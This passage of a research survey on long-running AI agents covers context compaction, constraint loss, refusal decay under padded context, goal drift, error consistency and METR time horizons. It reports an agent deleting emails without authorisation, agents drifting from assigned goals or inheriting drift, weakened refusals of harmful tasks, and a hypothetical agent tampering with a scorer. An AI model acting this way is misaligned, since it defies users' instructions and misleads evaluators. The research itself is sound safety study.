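The action limit could lower the score further. Even with the full history, a rerun would need more actions than the original run up to half of the time, because both would be attempts from the same starting point. More than 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions, so the whole 43-point drop can't be attributed to compaction.

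The gap between the best and worst summarisers is firmer evidence. The agent, starting point and action limit were the same for each task, so only the summaries or chance can explain the 22.5-point difference. The 95% intervals for the two models, 62.0–74.5% and 40.0–52.5%, do not overlap.

To see what the summaries lost, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information that each task still required, about 28 items on average, and check whether the summaries contained it. It judged that 69% of the items had survived, 25% were missing and about 6% were distorted. Among failed runs, those whose summary lacked an important fact were 18 points more likely to repeat finished work. Distortions could instead mislead the agent. If the summary presented a guess as an established fact, for example, the agent could build on it without checking.

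Summarising can also help. In one search, an agent had spent 145 rounds looking for the publisher of an article about a literary critic. The right article had appeared in the results of round 22, but the agent had not opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted the overlooked result, and the agent confirmed the answer in three more actions, compared with 49 more in the original run.

### Where the work is stored

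Salle and colleagues found that summarising an agent's history did little harm, while Chen and colleagues found that it did a great deal. Much of the difference probably depends on whether the agent's work exists outside its context. A coding agent saves its changes in files, so it can still see them if the summary leaves them out. A web search agent's notes on which candidates it has ruled out, and why, exist only in its context, so it loses whatever the summary omits.

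Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the history altogether. The table shows success rates for runs cut at different points.

| What the agent starts with | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software: original files, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Software: files as the first part left them, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software: the same files and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
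| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

Success in the first row falls because the agent has to do the whole job with fewer and fewer actions. At the latest cut, the saved files alone raise success by 56 points, and the summary adds another 14. Software continuations succeeded 87% of the time when the first part of the run had already changed a file, compared with 53% when it had not.

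In search tasks, success falls from 52.9% to 34.6% as the agent's history is cut later. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the increasing amount of evidence found only in the context. Yet the summary raises success by 26 to 27 points at every cut, so having fewer actions left may explain much of the fall. Chen and colleagues argue against that explanation because, among searches cut at the same point, those with more actions left did not clearly succeed more often.

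All three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks leave the agent's work on disk and allow hours to reread files and redo lost work. They also mostly award partial credit, so an agent that forgets one detail loses a few points rather than failing the whole task. CompAct-Bench strictly limits the number of actions and counts only complete success. It also compresses histories so short that no ordinary harness would compress them. For example, a software repair cut at 25% has a history of about 2,300 tokens, which leaves roughly 230 for the summary.

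Li and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, once with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions, and once with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. It solved 59.8% of the tasks with compaction and 59.5% without. The compacted runs could use more text in total, up to four windows' worth, which may have made up for some losses. Still, compaction evidently need not hurt performance much when an agent's work is in its files.

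### Rules that exist only in the conversation

An agent's files record what it has built, but usually not what the user prohibited. ProgramBench's instructions prohibit three things: copying the original program, using the internet and submitting anything but the agent's own implementation. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check whether each summary still stated these rules. On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, although the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints. A researcher who labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels mostly agreed with them, and most disagreements were over rules that the model marked as present and the researcher marked as missing.

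The models differ greatly in how many rules their summaries omit.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Once a rule is missing, the next summary has no source for it, so losses can accumulate. But the rise from about one missing rule to two probably overstates this effect. Opus compacts less often than the GPT models, so it probably produced fewer of the late summaries, and part of the rise would then come from the change in the mix of models. In any case, the first summary loses the most rules. If every summary lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, less than 3% would be left after ten summaries, but 36% were.

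In real use, the losses are smaller and depend on the type of instruction. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded coding sessions between people and agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them according to one judging model and 24.5% according to another. It omitted 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary mainly includes what is needed to continue the task, which an agent can do without the restrictions.

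*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind HORIZON) reports a much lower survival rate. On average, only 17% of the constraints added to histories that were mostly 100,000 tokens long survived compaction. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier version of this test, now called CONPACT, under the name COMPINT.

Several features of the test lower that figure. Two of the seven compaction methods don't use a language model to write a summary, and both preserved almost none of the constraints. One keeps only the five latest turns, so it always loses a constraint from the first turn. If the average weights all seven methods equally, the other five preserved about 24%. The chat histories also consist of about 128 unrelated conversations joined together, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer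 applicable. But joining doesn't explain all of the loss, because only 8.4% of the constraints survived in uninterrupted research sessions, where the same model did the research and wrote the summary. No method preserved more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that came from real software requests.

In one set of histories, constraints survived summarisation about 90% of the time when the histories were 10,000 tokens long, and less often as they grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to leave out more. Summarising earlier may not help, because it means summarising more often. If each of ten summaries independently has a 90% chance of preserving a constraint, the constraint has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

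A missing constraint matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. Wang and colleagues therefore also define

effective retention = (c − b) / (u − b),

where c is the rate of compliance after compaction, b is the rate when nobody ever stated the constraint, and u is the rate when the constraint follows the summary. If a model complies 60% of the time without the constraint, 95% of the time with it and 67% after compaction, effective retention is 0.2. All the open-weight summarisers fell well short of 1.

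In another experiment, an agent based on gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The agent had received no such message before compaction, so comparing sessions by what their summaries contained is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 whose summary included it. The effective sample is smaller than 100, because the sessions combine 20 random starting points with five versions of the message.

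Even when the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so forgetting the instruction was not the only problem. In one published example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

Salle and colleagues found no clear link, in longer projects, between a summary omitting a rule and the agent breaking it. On ProgramBench, agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had omitted it and 0.3% where it had not. In the recorded sessions, the figures were 29% and 19% among constraints that became relevant again. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before their first compaction.

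Keeping a separate list of the user's constraints prevents most of the loss. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the constraints from the history and attached them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them in all three settings. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to constraints helped less, and fewer than 40% survived in the joined conversations.

### Memory over many sessions

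An assistant that works with someone for months has to condense its history repeatedly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a benchmark called AgingBench. After each session, a memory system combines its stored notes with the new conversation, and at intervals the agent answers questions about earlier sessions. The study tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, and it distinguishes four kinds of ageing.

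| Kind | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting the notes removes a detail | Share of facts missing from memory at the last check |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | Share of changed values for which the answer is an old version |
| Maintenance | An event such as a change of model damages the memory | Extra loss of facts compared with a run without the event |

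Zhu and colleagues locate failures by replacing parts of the memory with perfect versions. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly, 60% when it always receives the right entries from its own notes, and 90% when it receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. Poor searching then accounts for 10 points and poor note-taking for 30. The remaining 10 points are questions the agent gets wrong even when given the evidence.

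Accuracy generally declined over the sessions, at a rate that depended on the memory system. Agents did especially badly on questions about a history of changes, such as how often a value had changed or what it had been before. This happened even with the whole history in the context, so better summaries alone would not solve it. When the model that maintained the notes was replaced, agents lost facts that the old model had preserved, but the change hardly affected systems that store and search the original entries.

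### Training models to summarise

Li and colleagues found that the choice of summariser affects an agent's success even when a run needs only about one summary. GLM-4.7-Flash was the agent in every run, but its success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which of three models wrote the summaries.

The CompactionRL method trains one model to do both the work and the summarising. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The actions and summaries in a run share a single reward, which depends on whether the final result is correct. Summaries are not scored separately because it is hard to say in advance which details the agent will need.

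Compaction splits a run into segments, which complicates the training. If every segment counted equally, runs with more compactions would have more influence, so the method weights every generated token equally. To avoid treating each segment as if the run had ended there, it also multiplies the segment's estimated contribution to success by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments and γλ is slightly less than 1. An early summary therefore gets less credit for the final result than one written just before the end.

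The table gives success rates on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

| Training and test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training, no compaction | 47.3% | 14.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| No extra training, compaction | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary training, no compaction | 52.5% | 16.9% | 58.3% | 20.2% |
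| Ordinary training, compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| CompactionRL, compaction | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Ordinary training improved GLM-4.7-Flash when the harness did not compact the agent's history, but with compaction the trained model did worse than the untrained one. CompactionRL gave the best result in every column of the results. During GLM-4.5-Air's training, the summaries became longer and more detailed when the reward applied to them, and shorter when it did not. Li and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, used CompactionRL in its training.

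The reward depends only on whether the result is correct, so it encourages a model to preserve the path of a half-edited file but doesn't encourage it to preserve a user's instruction that the tests don't check.

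## Whether refusals, goals and consistency hold up in long runs

An agent can lose an instruction when a harness summarises its history, but it can also stop following one that is still in its context. Researchers therefore measure whether an agent refuses harmful tasks, keeps to its assigned goal and behaves the same way in repeated runs, as well as how capable it is. These behaviours can decline at a different rate from ability. If the agent's ability has already fallen when its refusals weaken, it can do little harm. Otherwise, it may carry out requests late in a run that it would have refused at the start.

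Measuring whether refusals, goals and consistency hold up requires a separate curve for each, plotted against the same context length or number of steps. None of the experiments below includes a model from 2026, so they don't show how the leading models of mid to late 2026 behave.

### Refusals in a padded context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded the prompts of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several tool calls. The tasks use simulated tools and fall into eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. The researchers also ran benign versions. They used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, to keep poor planning from affecting the results. In most runs, they added up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, articles on related subjects or descriptions of other tasks.

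Each run gets a rubric score from 0 to 1 for the parts of the task it completed, and a language model judges whether the agent refused. The table shows how the results changed between no padding and 200,000 tokens of random padding (150,000 for GPT-5).

| Model and context window | Score on benign tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million | 80% to 40% | About 5% to about 40% |
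| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Down to zero | About 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Down 10 points | Slightly down, then up near the limit |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens | Very high throughout |

The result for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its main text reports half the original rate. The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 is also uncertain because the paper reports it at 200,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's listed context window.

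The abstract also states that the two models with the largest windows lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens. This fits Grok 4 Fast, which dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1-nano's benign scores stayed fairly stable up to 100,000 and had halved by 200,000. In a further test at 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano performed even worse but refused less often than at 200,000.

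The easiest version of the benchmark has at most 44 tasks, so a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The large shifts in refusals are therefore probably real, but the smaller ones could be due to chance. Padding also differs from a real long run because it adds text without any earlier actions by the agent.

### Lost ability or better refusal

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks was about a third of its original level. This looks like an improvement in safety, but the agent had also become worse at harmless work. If an agent that refuses earns no points, then roughly

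harmful score = (1 − refusal rate) × ability,

where ability is the score when the agent does attempt the task. The share of harmful tasks that GPT-4.1-nano attempted fell from about 95% to 60%, or to 0.63 of its earlier level. If the benign score is a fair measure of ability, ability fell to 0.5 of its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives 0.32, close to the observed drop to a third. Lost ability therefore accounts for at least as much of the apparent improvement as the added refusals do. The estimate is rough because agents can earn partial credit before refusing and sometimes refuse benign tasks too.

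Comparing scores on harmful and benign tasks at the same context length separates increased refusal from lost ability. If the harmful score falls while the benign score holds, the agent is refusing more. If both fall by the same proportion, it has probably lost ability. It also helps to compare refusal rates, because an agent that refuses more of both kinds of task may be reacting to the padding rather than to the harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals.

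A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous, because an agent that produces confused text neither refuses nor does the task, and a judge may count that as not refusing. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it scored zero on benign tasks at that length, so it could not have completed harmful ones either. The same drop in refusals would be much more serious in a model that can still work at that length. Some 2026 models still find information almost perfectly at several hundred thousand tokens on MRCR, but those scores don't measure whether the models still refuse harmful requests at that length.

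The refusal rate also doesn't show when an agent refused. In a small share of cases, agents refused only after calling at least one tool, and this share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. If an agent gathers information for a fraud and then declines to send the final message, the run counts as a refusal, although the agent's earlier actions may already have done harm.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

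Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulation in which an agent manages a hedge fund's investments. The agent's standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the agent receives a budget and buys or sells stocks. The profitable stocks have high emissions and the clean ones grow slowly, so the agent must choose between profit and the environment. News articles and emails, such as a pension fund's complaint about its returns, push the agent towards the competing goal, but none directly tells it to change its goal.

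The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, the failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal. The researchers set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so chance alone can produce a small positive score. If the difference were +0.1 in half of the pairs and −0.1 in the other half, the average drift would be 0.05 instead of zero.

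When the agent faced pressure from the start, the wording of the goal greatly affected how much the agent drifted. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 across models and goals. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the alternative.

To test the effect of run length, Arike and colleagues had the agent pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch on its own to reducing emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the second always lasted ten steps. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks more than it did in its baseline, and even after 64 steps it drifted only slightly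 through inaction.

The researchers then tested whether the added text caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. Distance from the original instructions therefore explains little of the drift. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agent was copying the pattern in its history, much as in self-conditioning. But an agent that copies gibberish can't call its tools, and the score counts its failure to invest as drift, so the test doesn't distinguish an agent that has lost its goal from one that can no longer act on it. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

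### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models mostly resist the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models that included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They used a score based on the current portfolio,

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total,

where "aligned" and "misaligned" are the amounts invested for and against the assigned goal. A portfolio that is 80% aligned and 20% misaligned scores 0.2. Unlike the earlier score, which accumulates over the run, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its course. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to zero.

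The results changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. So a model that keeps to its goal in its own runs may still abandon it when continuing another agent's work.

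Menon and colleagues also tested goal switching, this time with profit as the final goal. GPT-4o-mini worked through a first phase of 16 or 32 steps, then ten more steps, before a newer model took over for another ten. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a drift of zero. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did, and most models had higher drift scores than in the shorter runs.

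Part of this increase may come from how the score is calculated. Most of the models identified the new goal and invested new money correctly, but they failed to sell the old stocks. Suppose an agent receives the same budget every quarter, stock prices don't change and GPT-4o-mini buys only the wrong stocks before the handover, which comes after 26 quarters in the shorter version and 42 in the longer one. If the new agent then buys only the right stocks for ten quarters and sells nothing, the drift score ends at 0.72 in the shorter version and 0.81 in the longer one. The new agent behaves identically in both, but it inherits more of the wrong stocks in the longer version. Scoring new purchases separately from the whole portfolio would show whether the agent's decisions also got worse.

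Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini often kept old stocks until the prompt explicitly stated that the budget included current holdings. How often a model followed its standing instructions over a contradictory user message was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3-235B followed them more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift.

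In a second simulation, the agent orders an emergency room queue and has to put insured patients first, despite pressure to prioritise the most severely ill. Drift is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient is ahead. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that inherited drift depends strongly on the task. The score measures only obedience, so an agent that puts a dying uninsured patient first counts as having drifted.

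### Consistent and random errors

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used them to ask whether advanced systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably. They split a model's error into a consistent part, called squared bias, and a random part, called variance. Error-incoherence is the random part as a share of the whole,

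error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

One can write an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right answer. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average. In this invented example, the right answer is A.

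| Answers in ten runs | Total error | Consistent part | Random part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A five times, B five times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The researchers mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, but this one gave similar results. For software repairs, they recorded which of a project's tests each attempt passed. They generally ran every question or task at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and it also rose with the number of actions in software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a safety question about being disconnected.

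Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found that the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence in most cases. Spontaneously long reasoning may therefore be a sign of a model's uncertainty rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

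Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or slightly more so. In an artificial task where small models imitated a step-by-step optimisation procedure, the consistent part of the error fell faster than the random part as model size increased.

Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With ten independent answers, the variance in the table's second row falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the squared bias stays at 0.5, and error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. Averaging is less useful for an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because irreversible actions cannot be averaged.

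### Objections to the measure

The researchers initially called their measure "incoherence", a name that suggested more than it measures. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that the ratio ignores how large the error is. A model that almost never fails can score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The table shows the same problem. When all the wrong answers are the same, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so a model can score higher by being right more often. Higher accuracy can't easily explain the main finding, though, because accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

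In replies to RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also conceded that their blog post had overstated some implications, and they revised it. But they defended the ratio as a way to describe the errors that remain as models improve. They argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would produce consistent errors.

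*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the comparison of shorter and longer runs on the same question. A question may have only one answer that looks plausible after a short argument, but several that longer arguments can support. The question itself would then make longer runs disagree more, whichever model answered it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects to combining failures with different causes and remedies into a single number.

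The best-supported result is that errors become less consistent as sequences get longer, and RobertM accepts that the paper could fairly have reported this. Hägele and colleagues conclude from it that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, but that conclusion is much less certain. Their measure requires a known right answer, so it can't show whether a model has a hidden goal in open-ended work.

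Error-incoherence also compares the outcomes of separate runs, not the decisions within one run. In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps, and the models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one perfectly from then on. If an agent followed the old goal in half of its runs and the new one in the other half, its error-incoherence would be 0.5, even though it pursued a single goal throughout the rest of each run. An agent can therefore score high even if it steadily pursues the wrong goal until a run ends.

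## Time horizons and the rate of failure within a task

The experiments with padding, planted errors and added subtasks lengthen one kind of task. For its 50% time horizon, METR instead compares hundreds of different tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so the measure can cover work lasting from a few seconds to many hours. It has also led to a dispute about whether an agent's hazard (its chance of failing at the next moment) falls, stays constant or rises as it works through a task.

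### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues needed some tasks easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark covered that range, so they combined three. One has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The original combined suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

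People with the relevant skills first attempt the tasks, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time. Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates their success rate to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours with β = 1 and 48 minutes with β = 0.6. These are hours of human work, and the agent itself may take much more or less time.

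The two horizons can grow at different rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was almost five times as long as the earlier model's, but the 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Across all the models in the 2025 paper, however, both horizons doubled about every seven months.

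In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, TH1.1, and named the original TH1.0. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, including 155 from TH1.0. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR left out models that were no longer available, needed large changes to the harness, or had been far behind the best models of their time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated METR page, states that METR may also skip new releases because its capacity is limited.

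### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR fits its curve as if the time a human needs for each task were known exactly, although that time may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Adding the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes longer than the average successful attempt suggests.

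An error that changed the human time for every task by the same factor would change the models' horizons but not their doubling time. For example, if every human time were half its true value, every horizon would be too. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows. Witkin objects more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

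The curve also assumes that tasks get harder for AI systems by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response models, which estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability from the pattern of successes, and allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to curve. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did.

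### When agents solve most of the tasks

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

The estimate quickly becomes unstable. Suppose, for example, that the longest tasks in a suite take people eight hours and β is 0.8.

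| Success on the 8-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 23 hours |
| 80% | 45 hours |

With ten such tasks, two more successes raise the estimate from 13 hours to 45, both longer than any task in the suite. The horizon is just as sensitive to how evaluators count cheating. Suppose the agent passes 80% of its runs on these tasks, but in a quarter of those passes it tampered with the scoring program instead of doing the work. If the evaluators accept all the passes, the horizon is 45 hours. If they exclude the runs with cheating, the success rate is 75% and the horizon is 32 hours. If they count those runs as failures, the horizon is 13 hours.

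Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that agents have outgrown the suite only at the 50% success level. The best models still solve many of the tasks less than 80% or 95% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore worth reporting too, since it falls at task lengths where the suite has more tasks.

METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities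 are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America also reports that task length doubled every four months on the original plot. Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, so the shorter figure probably reflects models that METR added later.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A time horizon based on such tasks can therefore grow quickly without models improving as much at work such as choosing a research direction. Judgement tasks are also harder to measure in human time, because two people who each spend four hours designing an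 evaluation may produce work of very different quality.

### Constant or declining hazard

If the hazard is constant, as Ord proposed in 2025, the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent that has worked that long without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again. Ord found that the resulting exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one parameter instead of two. Under the exponential curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 19 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

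People did not fit this pattern. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have reduced it to about 0.4%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the data combine people of different ability, and the less able tend to fail earlier, so the curve would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard.

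In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the agents' results. It is

success = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale and k, the shape, sets how the hazard changes. With k = 1, the hazard is constant. With k below 1 it falls, and with k above 1 it rises. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard after eight hours is about a twelfth of what it was after one minute. Newer models had longer timescales but hardly different shapes.

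These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The next table shows what the two views and a logistic curve like METR's imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 16 hours | Success at 32 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard | 7 minutes | 155 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 25 seconds | 73 minutes | 35% | 20% |
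| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 92 seconds | 85 minutes | 36% | 25% |

For the first two rows, the horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k). For an 80% success rate, the ratio of logarithms is 0.322. With a constant hazard (k = 1), a 50% horizon of 8 hours therefore gives an 80% horizon of 155 minutes. With a falling hazard (k = 0.6), the multiplier is 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.151, and the 80% horizon is 73 minutes. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the falling hazard does worse on tasks shorter than that horizon and better on longer ones.

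Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 80% horizon was short relative to its 50% horizon. A lower k would explain this, but Hamilton's estimate of k for the model was similar to that for other agents. Instead, the model's timescale was close to that of people. Ord suggests the data for any single model may be too noisy.

### Why the horizon curve can't reveal the hazard

The success rates at one hour and at eight hours come from different tasks, but all these analyses read the curve as if it followed one task from start to finish. As the averaging example with easy and hard tasks showed, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards looks like a single task with a falling hazard. Ord had already raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

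Zhao proves how little the curve can show. The proof uses a frailty model, in which every task has its own difficulty factor Z and the agent completes it with probability

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k).

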